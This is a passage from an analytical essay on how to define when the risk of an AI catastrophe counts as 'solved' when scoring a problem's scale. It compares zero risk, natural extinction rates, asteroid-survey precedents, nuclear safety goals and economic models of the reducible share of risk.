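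Yampolskiy concludes that safe AI is impossible, but he quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that this is a claim about every possible design and one counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that". The history of software bugs is evidence for the latter, not a proof. Rice's theorem is a proof, but it rules out a checker that works on every program, and humanity wouldn't need one if it could build a single system and prove it safe.

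Researchers who want strong assurances often aim for something short of zero. Großmann describes Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal to combine a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe and a verifier. Its quantitative guarantees would hold only if the model and the specification were good enough, which he thinks is a lot to assume in a changing world. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) deals with AI that controls physical machines, where the required failure rate is often below one in a million. Failures that rare leave little real-world data, so developers have to rely on simulations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) discusses a separate AI that would estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks a safety rule, and could reject the action.

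Großmann replies that rare failures add up. If each use of a system has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 63%. He is right that a low failure rate per use can be misleading. But r0 and r* are probabilities of a catastrophe over the whole period, so a careful estimate of them already accounts for the number of uses and the chance that a failure spreads. That failures accumulate is a reason to estimate these probabilities carefully, but it doesn't determine which endpoint to choose.

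Even if Yampolskiy is right that the risk can never reach zero once superintelligence exists, the zero endpoint still gives a usable figure for scale, because scale doesn't depend on how likely success is. "Cure cancer" scores 12 on the rubric whether or not anyone expects a cure. Doubts about success should lower the solvability score instead, where 80,000 Hours treats a 10% chance of solving a whole problem like a certain 10% reduction. If doubling the research effort would lower the AI risk by only 1% of its starting value, solvability drops to 4 and scale stays at 16. Yampolskiy's argument might even increase the scale score, since someone persuaded by it would probably estimate a higher starting risk.

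He would resist this reasoning, because he holds that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". That is true of the outcome, since humanity either survives or doesn't, but the probability of catastrophe can fall by degrees. For a danger faced once, cutting that probability from 10% to 1% achieves nine tenths of what cutting it to zero would. His position is stronger if the protection has to last indefinitely.

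Solving the technical problem is also different from removing the risk. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith calls the problem solved if people have built superintelligent agents and can safely draw on their main abilities, without having lost control to AI. He deliberately doesn't require permanent safety, or even safety for the next few decades, so one developer could succeed by his definition while a less cautious one was about to cause a catastrophe. Solving alignment and eliminating the risk from AI are therefore different endpoints, and it would be a mistake to use the first to estimate solvability and the second to estimate scale.

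Humanity could also bring this risk to zero by never building the technology, as Yampolskiy recommends in calling for a permanent ban. Carlsmith would say this avoids the problem rather than solving it. Both routes could remove the same ten percentage points, but a ban might also deprive the world of the benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases, unless people found another way to get them. The formula r0 × V leaves out that loss, so anyone comparing a ban with safety research has to subtract it separately.

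## Solving as returning to a background rate

Ben thinks every age lives with some danger and would accept a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe, but he hasn't said where the 1% comes from. A "background" level of risk could mean the rate at which nature produces the same hazard, the total risk the world would face without AI, or the level of risk a society is willing to tolerate. These meanings set different points at which the risk counts as solved, and Ben's 1% doesn't fit all of them.

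### The natural rate of the same hazard

Diseases, asteroids and volcanoes threatened people long before anyone could do much about them. If we take "every age" literally, the background level is the risk our ancestors also faced.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used how long humans have survived to estimate how high the natural risk of human extinction could be. This method accounts for natural hazards nobody has thought of, which adding up the known ones would miss. If humanity has the same chance μ of going extinct every year, its chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, their chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower.

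| Record of survival | Chance of such a record at the bounding rate | Upper bound per year | Upper bound per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

The evidence for the lower bounds is weaker. If the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, one species in ten would still survive for 200,000 years, so surviving that long is only modest evidence against a risk that high.

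If the danger from AI falls within this century, Ben's 1% is too high to be the natural rate of extinction. It exceeds even the most cautious upper bound on that rate. At 1% per century, humanity would have had less than a one in 500 million chance of surviving 2,000 centuries.

Even if the risk rose and fell over time, the same calculation limits its average. But the method covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk since prehistory, so it puts no limit on the risk from nuclear weapons or AI.

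A record of survival can also mislead. Only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can date its own fossils, so any species that does this calculation may inevitably find a long record, even if most such species die out early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by adding the arrival of scientific observers to their model as a second random event. If that event is equally likely in every year, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however unlikely it is. If species typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that developed science in time would have to do so quickly, and they would look back on roughly 1,000 years of history, not 200,000.

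The objection works only if science almost never arrives early. If science always took about 200,000 years, every observer would see a record at least that long, so its length would not be evidence about the risk. A model in which science needs many separate steps comes close to this, but the model needs about 16 steps to make the present record unsurprising at the 1-in-14,000 rate. With that many steps, the chance of science arriving within the first 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider absurdly overconfident. They point out that people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

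Art is a long way from fossil dating, so that evidence is only suggestive. Other species provide a better check, since their extinctions have little to do with whether humans became scientists. The highest extinction rate the paper cites for mammals is about 1 in 560,000 per species per year. Mass extinctions have occurred roughly once every 30 million years. Both rates are far below 1 in 14,000, though the mammal rate is slightly above the tightest bound in the table.

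For pandemics, solving the problem completely can mean returning the risk to its natural rate. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the paper's authors, published rough estimates for the next hundred years in *The Precipice* (2020), and 80,000 Hours reproduces them in *The case for reducing existential risks*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes a collapse without recovery as well as extinction, at about 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. If the total risk from pandemics were 10%, returning to his estimate of the natural level would remove 9.99 percentage points.

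Even for pandemics, it isn't obvious what "natural" means. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Ord doesn't class naturally arising pandemics as a natural risk. Air travel and modern medicine have changed how far a disease can spread, so the endpoint could be the risk that natural germs pose today or the risk they posed in prehistory. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that someone who believes natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, and by at least 870 if the tightest bound is right.

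AI risk has no natural rate, because nature doesn't produce AI systems. On this reading, r* is zero, the scale is the full ten percentage points, and Ben's answer is the same as Ana's.

### How asteroid surveys took a risk below its natural rate

A natural rate isn't a lower limit on risk either. In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects about a kilometre across, according to *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (2023). *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) uses two estimates from Ord of the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth in the next century. The chance is about 1 in 5,000 without the evidence from asteroid surveys and about 1 in 120,000 with it.

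The figure of 1 in 5,000 is an average based on past impacts, and it covers every large asteroid near the Earth, including those no one had located. When astronomers find one and calculate that it will miss, they remove its share of the risk from the estimate. This is how the estimate fell without anyone moving an asteroid. The researcher Farnocchia explains in *Earth is safe from a devastating asteroid impact for 1,000 years (probably)* that none of the large objects found so far has any risk of hitting the Earth in the next 100 years.

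NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 known asteroids larger than a kilometre and estimates that about 50 remain to be found. If each of those 50 carries an average share of the original risk, together they carry about 5% of it, or roughly 1 in 90,000. This is fairly close to Ord's estimate.

For asteroids of 10 kilometres or more, Newberry puts the chance of impact at 1 in 1.5 million before the surveys and gives a figure of 1 in 150 million after them. Newberry words the later figure as the chance of an impact that causes extinction, so the apparent hundredfold drop may be between two different measures.

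The search for smaller asteroids is much less complete, which makes it easier to distinguish the long-run frequency of impacts from the probability of one in the coming century. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated the paths of five million objects over 150 years, and three hit the Earth. Scaled to the estimated 22,800 real objects wider than 140 metres, this implies about nine impacts every 100,000 years, or nearly a 1% chance per century. The figure is rough, since one hit more or fewer would change it by a third. They add that discoveries have arguably "retired" between 38% and 55% of this probability, because no known object has a meaningful chance of impact. These discoveries lower the probability for the coming century by telling astronomers more about the objects that could cause an impact, but they don't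 change the long-run frequency.

A survey can also raise the estimated risk. The estimated chance of an impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4 rose to 3.1% before further observations brought it down to 0.004%, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*. If the surveys had found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth, the estimate for the century would have jumped from 1 in 5,000 to near certainty. Averaged over everything a survey might find, the estimated risk is the same after the survey as before it.

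The surveys were worth paying for because a warning lets people act. Newberry estimates that they cost about $31,600 per life saved in expectation, using a total cost of $600 million, a 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact, 1.9 billion deaths if it happened, and a placeholder 1 in 20 chance that early warning would avert them. Deflection would lower the actual number of impacts as well as the estimated risk. NASA's DART spacecraft has already changed the orbit of a moon about 150 metres wide that circles an asteroid, and Nugent and colleagues think a similar mission could plausibly stop an impactor of roughly that size, given years to decades of notice.

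An evaluator who used the natural rate as the endpoint before the surveys began would have given asteroids a scale of zero, because the risk was already at that rate. Today the risk is below that rate, so the scale would be negative. Yet by Newberry's figures, the remaining 1 in 120,000 risk still amounts to almost 16,000 expected deaths over a century, and finding the last large asteroids might bring that number close to zero. Reducing a risk below its natural rate can therefore still do good.

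### The risk in a world without AI

Ben might mean that he wants the world to be as safe as it would have been without AI. That world would still have nuclear weapons and laboratories that could engineer a virus. In Ord's table, the largest risks apart from AI are engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers, at about 1 in 30 each. All the risks except AI add up to about 9%.

This rules out another explanation of Ben's 1%, at least for anyone who accepts Ord's numbers. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* argues that even this may understate the uncertainty. If all the estimates were off by that much in the same direction, the total without AI would be 3% or 27%. Others start from much lower figures. 80,000 Hours reports that philosopher Will MacAskill puts the whole risk of extinction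 this century at around 1%.

The total risk with AI has to be compared with the total risk without it. Using the 9% as r* in the scale formula would be a mistake, because the stipulated 10% is the risk from AI alone. Subtracting 9% from it would leave one percentage point and a score of 14. That would treat a world where AI has a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe, on top of a 9% chance from everything else, as equivalent to a world without AI.

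The answer then depends on what AI does to the other risks. It could make nuclear war more likely by destabilising the strategies countries use to deter one another, and it could make pandemics less likely, for example by helping scientists detect outbreaks early. The table below assumes that the other risks would be 9% without AI and adds percentages, ignoring the small chance of two catastrophes in the same century.

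| Effect of AI on the other risks | Other risks with AI | Total with AI | Total without AI | Difference (percentage points) | Scale score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 19% | 9% | 10 | 16 |
| Raises them by a third | 12% | 22% | 9% | 13 | 16.2 |
| Lowers them by a third | 6% | 16% | 9% | 7 | 15.7 |
| Removes them | 0% | 10% | 9% | 1 | 14 |

If AI has no effect on the other risks, their size cancels out and Ben again gets Ana's answer. (The other risks can still reduce the value of removing the risk from AI, but that is a separate matter.) If AI affects them, the scale is r0 plus the change AI makes to them. The scale could be negative if the other risks were above 10% and AI removed them all, because the world would be safer with a dangerous AI than with none.

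These sums also require a clear definition of "AI risk". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* says it is unclear whether Ord's 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI" covers only systems that pursue their own goals, or also misuse by people and side effects such as a less stable nuclear balance. If the stipulated 10% already includes a nuclear war that AI helps to start, counting that war again as an increase in nuclear risk would overstate the scale of the problem.

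Another problem with using a world without AI as the reference is that people who fund safety research hope for a world that has AI and avoids the catastrophe. Any effect AI has on pandemics or nuclear war would remain in that world, so solving the problem removes only ten percentage points. The figures in the table instead measure how much safer the world would be if nobody built AI, so they belong in an assessment of a ban.

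### The level that a society tolerates

Ben's 1% makes most sense as a level of danger he is prepared to accept. Nuclear regulators have been choosing such levels for decades. In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that designers should reduce the probability of dangerous accidents to "an acceptable minimum". Nobody had a method for estimating that probability until 1975, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, an advisory committee drew up the first trial set of numerical goals. Each risk had an upper limit, above which a plant would be unacceptable, and a lower level for plants to aim at.

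The committee based some of its numbers on a comparison with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For a nuclear plant producing the same amount, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. Plants that met the limits would still have to make improvements that cost up to about $1 million for each cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death averted.

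In 1986 the NRC set its safety goals for nuclear power relative to everyday risks. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents, and the NRC applies the same fraction to deaths from cancer. In 1990 the commission told its staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC 1998).

A society could set a threshold for AI by the same methods, although the results would vary a good deal. One rule would require AI to be no more dangerous than nature was. Another would copy the NRC's fraction and allow AI to add 0.1% of the risk from everything else, which is taken here to be 9%.

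| Possible standard for an AI catastrophe | r* | Risk to remove (percentage points) | Scale score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's 1% | 1% | 9 | 15.9 |
| The most cautious bound on natural extinction, per century | 0.7% | 9.3 | 15.9 |
| 0.1% of the risk from other causes | 0.009% | 9.99 | 16 |

The strictest threshold in the table is about a hundred times lower than Ben's, but with a starting risk of 10% the scores are almost identical. The choice of threshold matters much more for someone who thinks the risk is small. With a starting risk of 1.1%, Ben's threshold leaves only 0.1 percentage points to remove and gives a score of 12, while the zero endpoint gives 14.1. A starting risk of 0.5% is already below Ben's threshold, so the problem counts as solved from the start.

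A 1% standard also looks lenient for a catastrophe on this scale when compared with the nuclear figures. In 1976 the same advisory committee proposed that an accident about as serious as the crash of a mid-sized airliner should happen no more than once in a million years of running a reactor. For a hundred reactors operating for a century, that limit allows a 1% chance of at least one such accident. Ben is therefore willing to accept the same odds for an AI catastrophe that the committee proposed for something like a plane crash. The committee wanted rare accidents with many deaths to count for more than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents, which points towards a stricter limit for a global catastrophe.

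Britain's framework makes it clearer that a tolerable risk need not be a solved one. A 1992 document on nuclear power stations divided risks into three regions, according to *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry, and it remains central to decisions by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The official who launched *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* said that it starts from the idea that risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated", according to EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*.

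Suppose a government decided that a risk of AI catastrophe above 1% was unacceptable and a risk below 0.01% was broadly acceptable. Developers who reached 1% would still have to make every reasonably practicable reduction. The lower boundary is therefore the better candidate for r*, and it gives a scale of 9.99 percentage points. Work might stop between the two boundaries, at a point that depended on the price of further safety measures. But if r* were set there, a cheaper safety technique would make the problem look larger, just as a new vaccine would if scale depended on which diseases can be eradicated.

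People tolerate a risk because they get something in return, such as electricity, or because removing it would cost too much. Neither reason makes the remaining risk harmless. 80,000 Hours expects the world to have about 10 billion people by mid-century, so a 1% chance of extinction then would mean 100 million deaths in expectation. Ben may be right that society should spend its money elsewhere once the risk is that low, but his measure of scale counts those deaths as zero.

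## Solving as removing only the reducible part

Carla leaves more danger out of her measure of scale than Ben does. She thinks a 6% chance of catastrophe would remain, which means 600 million expected deaths with 10 billion people alive, compared with 100 million for Ben's 1%. She leaves out the 600 million because she believes no amount of effort could prevent them, so her answer depends on the reducible share φ, which she puts at 0.4, and on what she means by "no amount of effort".

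### A model with a floor under the risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, made φ part of a formal model. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers a society that faces a single danger of extinction about ten years from now and can spend some of its income on lowering it. His formula for the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·e^(−αNx)

Here δ0 is the chance of extinction if nobody spends on prevention, N is the number of people, x is what each person spends, and α measures how effective the spending is. The first term doesn't contain x, so spending can't change it. The second term is the reducible part, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as spending grows. With no spending, the factor is e^0 = 1 and the two terms add up to δ0. As spending grows without limit, the factor approaches zero and the risk approaches (1 − φ)δ0, which is the reducible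 endpoint r* with δ0 as the starting risk.

Since α is hard to picture, Jones sets it by asking what fraction of the reducible part a society would remove by spending an entire year's GDP. He calls this fraction ξ and puts it at one half. After spending g years' worth of GDP, the risk is then

(1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × (1 − ξ)^g

Jones's baseline sets δ0 at 1% and φ at 0.5. Spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending would bring it below 0.5%.

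The society should keep spending until the next dollar is worth more as consumption than as protection. Jones values a life at $10 million, as US policymakers do, and gives no weight to future generations. Changing φ alone gives these results:

| φ | Lowest attainable risk | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk after that spending | Share of the reducible part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
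| 0.2 | 0.8% | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.39% | 76% |

Even at the best level of spending, some reducible risk remains in every row. Society reaches the reducible endpoint only when nothing more can be done, and a sensible society would stop well before then.

Sometimes the best level of spending is zero. Jones gives an approximate condition for this:

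ξ × T × WTP < 1

T is the number of years before the danger arrives. WTP (willingness to pay) is the expected value of the lives that the reducible part of the risk would take, measured in years of GDP. In ten years, a typical American who is 40 today will have about 30 years left to live. Jones values those years at roughly 120 times a year's consumption, so WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If φ were five times lower, the left-hand side would be 0.6, and the society should spend nothing.

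Solving his equation without the approximation puts the cut-off at a φ of about 0.12. If δ0 were the stipulated 10% instead of 1%, the cut-off would be about 0.012. A 10% risk of which only a hundredth is reducible would therefore get no money from Jones's society, although it scores 16 for scale with the zero endpoint. (A society that cared about future generations would have a lower cut-off.)

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, in which the best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33.1% of runs. Five inputs varied at once: δ0 between 0% and 2%, φ between 0 and 1, ξ between 0 and 0.99, the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million, and T between 5 and 20 years. A tiny δ0 or ξ produces a zero as easily as a tiny φ does, so 33.1% is not the chance that φ is too low. When Jones let δ0 range up to 10% and kept φ's range the same, the zeros fell to 12.8% of runs and the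 average rose to 20.7% of GDP. The ranges are also assumptions, and letting φ fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability comes close to admitting that nobody knows its value.

These figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones's August 2025 slides use the same formula and report the same simulation results. The abstract of his chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) repeats the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considered.

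### φ as a convention and φ as a belief

Jones's results change a great deal with φ. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the endpoint cancels out, because φ can be used in two different ways. Among people who already agree on how far extra effort would lower the risk, the choice of φ is a convention, and it cancels out.

In Jones's model, φ, the reducible share of the risk, is a belief about the world. Jones varies φ while holding fixed ξ, the fraction of the reducible part that spending a year's GDP would remove. If φ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and ξ stays at one half, each dollar removes only two fifths as much risk as before.

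Anyone who revises φ therefore has to decide what else to revise, which depends on where the estimate of effectiveness came from. If engineers have tested a monitoring system and know roughly how many dangerous failures it catches, their evidence is about the reduction in risk itself, so a lower φ gives them little reason to change their estimate of that reduction. But if the estimate came from a rule of thumb, such as 10% of the solvable part per doubling, a lower φ reduces the value of the work in proportion.

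A lower φ can shrink the best budget even when the first dollar removes just as much risk. In Jones's baseline, cutting φ to 0.2 and raising ξ to about 0.82, which keeps the first dollar's effect the same, lowers the best budget from 15.8% of GDP to about 7.4%, because the reducible part of the risk runs out sooner. This difference matters to a government planning a decade of spending, though someone deciding where to send the next donation could ignore it.

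### Reducible by whom, by when and at what cost

"Reducible with unlimited spending" does not specify who is acting. If every government on Earth enforced a permanent ban on advanced AI, the stipulated risk would fall close to zero. So φ is close to 1 for humanity acting together, and the reducible endpoint is nearly the same as Ana's. Carla's 6% only makes sense if she has a less powerful actor in mind, such as the people and organisations who already work on AI safety.

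In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's self-interested choice leaves all of them worse off. Each company reasons that slowing down alone would change little. If that is right, the share of the risk that one company can remove by slowing down might be close to zero, while the share that all of them could remove together is large.

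The time available also limits how much of the risk can be removed. Jones finds that optimal spending is 16.9% of GDP a year if the danger is five years away, which removes 44% of the reducible part, and 10.2% a year if it is twenty years away, which removes 76%. He simplifies by using the same φ in both cases. Research that needs fifteen years of experiments can't finish in five at any price, so φ should probably be smaller when the deadline is close.

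Part of the risk counted as reducible in φ is also too expensive to remove in practice. With Jones's baseline figures, removing 99% of the reducible part would cost about 6.6 years' worth of GDP, or two thirds of the economy's output for a decade, which no society would pay.

Small budgets do very little in the same model. By Gilson's figures, 1% of American GDP is a little over $310 billion, so an extra $100 million is about 0.0003% of GDP. At Jones's baseline, that would remove about 0.0002% of the reducible part, which is below the bottom of the 80,000 Hours solvability table. Jones recommends large budgets because he puts a high value on the lives at risk, even though his baseline isn't an optimistic estimate of what money can buy. But his curve may underestimate what spending achieves in a young field, where the first few hundred million dollars can go to the best ideas.

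### Four minimums from burden-of-disease research

Epidemiologists have dealt with a similar ambiguity for decades. To estimate how much illness air pollution or smoking causes, they compare the world with one where people were less exposed, and they have to decide how much less. Forouzanfar, Afshin and colleagues (2016), in *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, credit Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez (1999) with identifying four possible comparisons. The table gives each one a rough counterpart for AI, and all its risk figures are stipulated.

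| Minimum | Meaning in health research | A counterpart for AI | r* | Points to remove | Scale score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | The exposure with the lowest risk, attainable or not | Nobody builds AI that could cause a catastrophe | 0% | 10 | 16 |
| Plausible | A level that people can imagine, though it may be neither likely nor feasible soon | Governments and developers do everything that informed people can imagine them doing | 6% | 4 | 15.2 |
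| Feasible | A level that some population has already reached | Every developer is as careful as the most careful one today | 7% | 3 | 15 |
| Cost-effective | The level after people have applied every cost-effective measure | Developers adopt every safety measure that is worth its price | 8% | 2 | 14.6 |

Carla's endpoint is closest to the plausible minimum, because she ignores price but not possibility.

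Researchers choose different minimums for different purposes. Forouzanfar and colleagues use the theoretical minimum throughout, which makes the burden of each risk factor as large as it can be. The theoretical minimum needn't be zero exposure. *Distribution of Major Health Risks* explains that zero is the right comparison for smoking but not for cholesterol or body-mass index, since nobody can live with a value of zero for either. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* applies the plausible minimum to diarrhoea. It compares the world with one in which everyone boils and filters their drinking water, keeps it clean afterwards, washes their hands with soap, and lives in a community where more than 75% of people have basic sanitation. It uses other minimums for other illnesses, depending on the evidence. *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors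 associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*, a study of Nigeria, uses the feasible minimum on the grounds that eliminating the risk factors completely is unrealistic.

The feasible minimum is the hardest to apply to AI. Health researchers can look for a country that already has clean water, but no population has gone through the arrival of superhuman AI and had its risk measured. The most careful developer is a poor substitute, because a careless competitor could cause a catastrophe that affects everyone.

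Setting r* at the cost-effective minimum creates a different problem, because it counts the value at stake twice, once as V and again through a larger r0 − r*. When more is at stake, more measures are worth their cost, so the remaining risk is lower. For example, when Jones adds a modest concern for future people, equal in number to those alive now, the best spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP and the remaining risk falls from 0.67% to 0.56%.

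Forouzanfar and colleagues also separate attributable burden from avoidable burden. Attributable burden is the illness people would not have today if their past exposure had been lower. Avoidable burden is the future illness people could prevent by changing their exposure now. For smoking, the two can differ greatly because a smoker who quits still carries some of the damage. A catastrophe that hasn't happened has no attributable burden in this sense, so any measure of its scale has to be a forecast of what people could still prevent.

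### Hopeless cases, winnable cases and unknown difficulty

Carla's 6% probably reflects her uncertainty about whether everyone's best efforts would prevent disaster. It could instead mean that even after those efforts, the outcome would still be a matter of chance, with a 6% probability of disaster.

Carla's uncertainty can be represented as a hundred equally likely cases, given everything she knows. In ninety of them, AI causes no catastrophe, with or without extra effort. In six, the catastrophe happens whatever anyone does, perhaps because the technical problem is too hard to solve in time. In the remaining four, the outcome depends on effort. A project that lowers the risk from 10% to 9% prevents the catastrophe in one of these four cases and doesn't change the outcome in any of the other 99.

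Counting only the reducible part of a risk changes how new information should affect a decision. If Carla learned that hers was not one of the six hopeless cases, the risk would fall to 4 in 94, or about 4.3%, and φ would rise from 0.4 to 1. The problem would shrink by more than half under the zero endpoint, but the risk that effort could remove would rise slightly, from 4 to 4.3 percentage points. If she learned instead that catastrophe was certain, work on the problem would be useless, yet the zero endpoint would give it the greatest possible scale.

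The risk r0 and its reducible fraction φ may be correlated, in which case an evaluator can't estimate them separately and multiply the averages. Say there is an even chance that the problem is hard, with a risk of 18% and a φ of 0.1, or easy, with a risk of 2% and a φ of 0.9. The reducible risk is 1.8 percentage points in either case, so the average is also 1.8 points. Multiplying the average risk of 10% by the average φ of 0.5 would wrongly give 5 points.

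A related mistake is to replace uncertainty about a problem's difficulty with a single best guess. This is most serious when the benefits arrive only on completion, as with a hundred-step proof that is worth little if nobody finds the last step. People often describe AI alignment as this kind of problem. The argument for joining such an effort tends to be that slightly more work would solve the problem. This would be a strong argument if we knew how much work the problem needed, but nobody does.

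Suppose the effort required lies somewhere between a low figure L and a high figure H, and that each tenfold range in between is equally likely to contain it. Raising total effort from z0 to z1 then solves the problem with probability

log(z1 ÷ z0) ÷ log(H ÷ L)

as long as both amounts lie between L and H. The wider the range, the smaller the chance that any given addition is the one that matters.

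If the world is on course to spend $1 billion in total, and success in Carla's four winnable cases would take between $1 billion and $100 billion, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, then another $1 billion would be enough in about 15% of them and would remove 0.6 percentage points of risk. Someone sure that success would take $1.5 billion would expect the same money to remove all four points. Someone sure that it would take $10 billion, the middle of the range on that scale, would expect the money to remove none. If the range ran up to $10 trillion, the extra $1 billion would remove only 0.3 points.

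In the example, $1 trillion might be enough in some of the six hopeless cases. Whether Carla calls those cases reducible depends on the largest sum she thinks anyone could raise, so φ grows with that sum until it excludes only the truly impossible cases.

The formula assumes that a partial solution is worth nothing, though it may have some value. It treats the uncertainty as evenly spread for convenience, and it assumes that Carla knows how much the rest of the world will spend.

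### Risks stated after the expected response

Toby Ord's published risk estimates in *The Precipice* already allow for the response he expects from humanity. Many forecasts instead assume business as usual, with concern and spending staying where they are. Ord thought this would exaggerate the danger, because people tend to respond as a threat grows. He compares business as usual to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and expects humanity to remove one before pulling the trigger.

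This choice lowers r0, and it can lower the reducible part by a larger proportion. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% under business as usual and the stipulated 10% after the response people are likely to make anyway, with a floor of 6% in both cases. If r0 is the business-as-usual risk, effort could remove 14 percentage points, so φ is 0.7. If r0 is the 10% from an estimate like Ord's, effort could remove only 4 points, over two thirds less, so φ is 0.4.

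Somebody deciding whether to add to the effort should use the lower figure, 10%, because the drop from 20% to 10% will happen without their help. A historian or a government that wants to know what the whole response was worth should use 20%. Jones's δ0 should be higher than either, since it is the risk with no mitigation. Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI already allows for a large response, so using it as δ0 in Jones's formula would wrongly treat it as the risk with no response.

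Estimates of neglectedness must use the same assumptions about future spending as r0. If r0 is based on the world spending far more in future, then today's small budget makes the problem look more neglected than it will be. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some problems will attract much more effort later, and says it has no general solution to this difficulty. It advises avoiding extremely high neglectedness ratings and thinking about where resources are heading. An evaluator who uses a figure like Ord's should also ask how much one more dollar adds to the effort already assumed in that figure.

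Past changes in an estimate are weak evidence about φ unless we know what caused them. In a later discussion of the risks in his book, Ord gives two reasons why the danger from climate change looks smaller than it once did. People have cut emissions below what they would have been, which lowered the risk. Scientists have also found evidence that the temperature won't respond to emissions as strongly as they had feared, so the risk was lower all along. Only the first reason shows that effort can reduce the risk. Similarly, if the estimated risk from AI fell from 10% to 8% because researchers found that the systems were easier to control than anyone had expected, the drop wouldn't show that safety work had removed two percentage points of risk or that more spending would remove another two.

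### Whether feasibility belongs in scale

Critics can object that Carla's endpoint mixes solvability into scale. The three-factor formula already covers doubts about feasibility under solvability, but she includes some of them in her measure of the problem's size. 80,000 Hours developed its more precise version of the framework partly because the informal one can lead to double counting, and a reducible endpoint makes it easy to count the same doubts under both factors.

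80,000 Hours, for example, rates ageing as huge in scale but very hard to solve. Suppose that only a tenth of the ill health it causes is preventable, and that doubling the research effort would prevent a tenth of that, or 1% of the whole. If scale includes all the ill health, the solvability score is 4. If scale includes only the preventable tenth, it falls by 2 points and solvability rises to 6, so the sum is the same. But a scorer who has lowered the scale because ageing is hard to prevent may then give it 4 for solvability for the same reason. The total would be 2 points too low, making the research look a tenth as valuable as it is (the reverse of the 1/φ error).

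Carla can avoid counting any doubt twice by measuring solvability as a share of the reducible part. Permanent obstacles then lower φ, and the cost of overcoming the others lowers the share that a doubling would solve. Separating the two is useful because problems with the same solvability score can have very different futures. Progress on a problem with a φ of 1 might be slow but continue for as long as people fund it, while progress on one with a φ of 0.05 might be quick but soon stop.

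That reply works best if φ describes what unlimited effort could achieve. Scale then changes only when people discover that something they thought impossible can be done, or the reverse, not when a safety technique gets cheaper.

Unlike Ana, Carla has to estimate how much of the risk no one could ever prevent, and there is hardly any evidence for that estimate. If she publishes only the scale, readers can't tell whether she thinks the risk is small, or large but mostly unpreventable.

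## How long the solution must last

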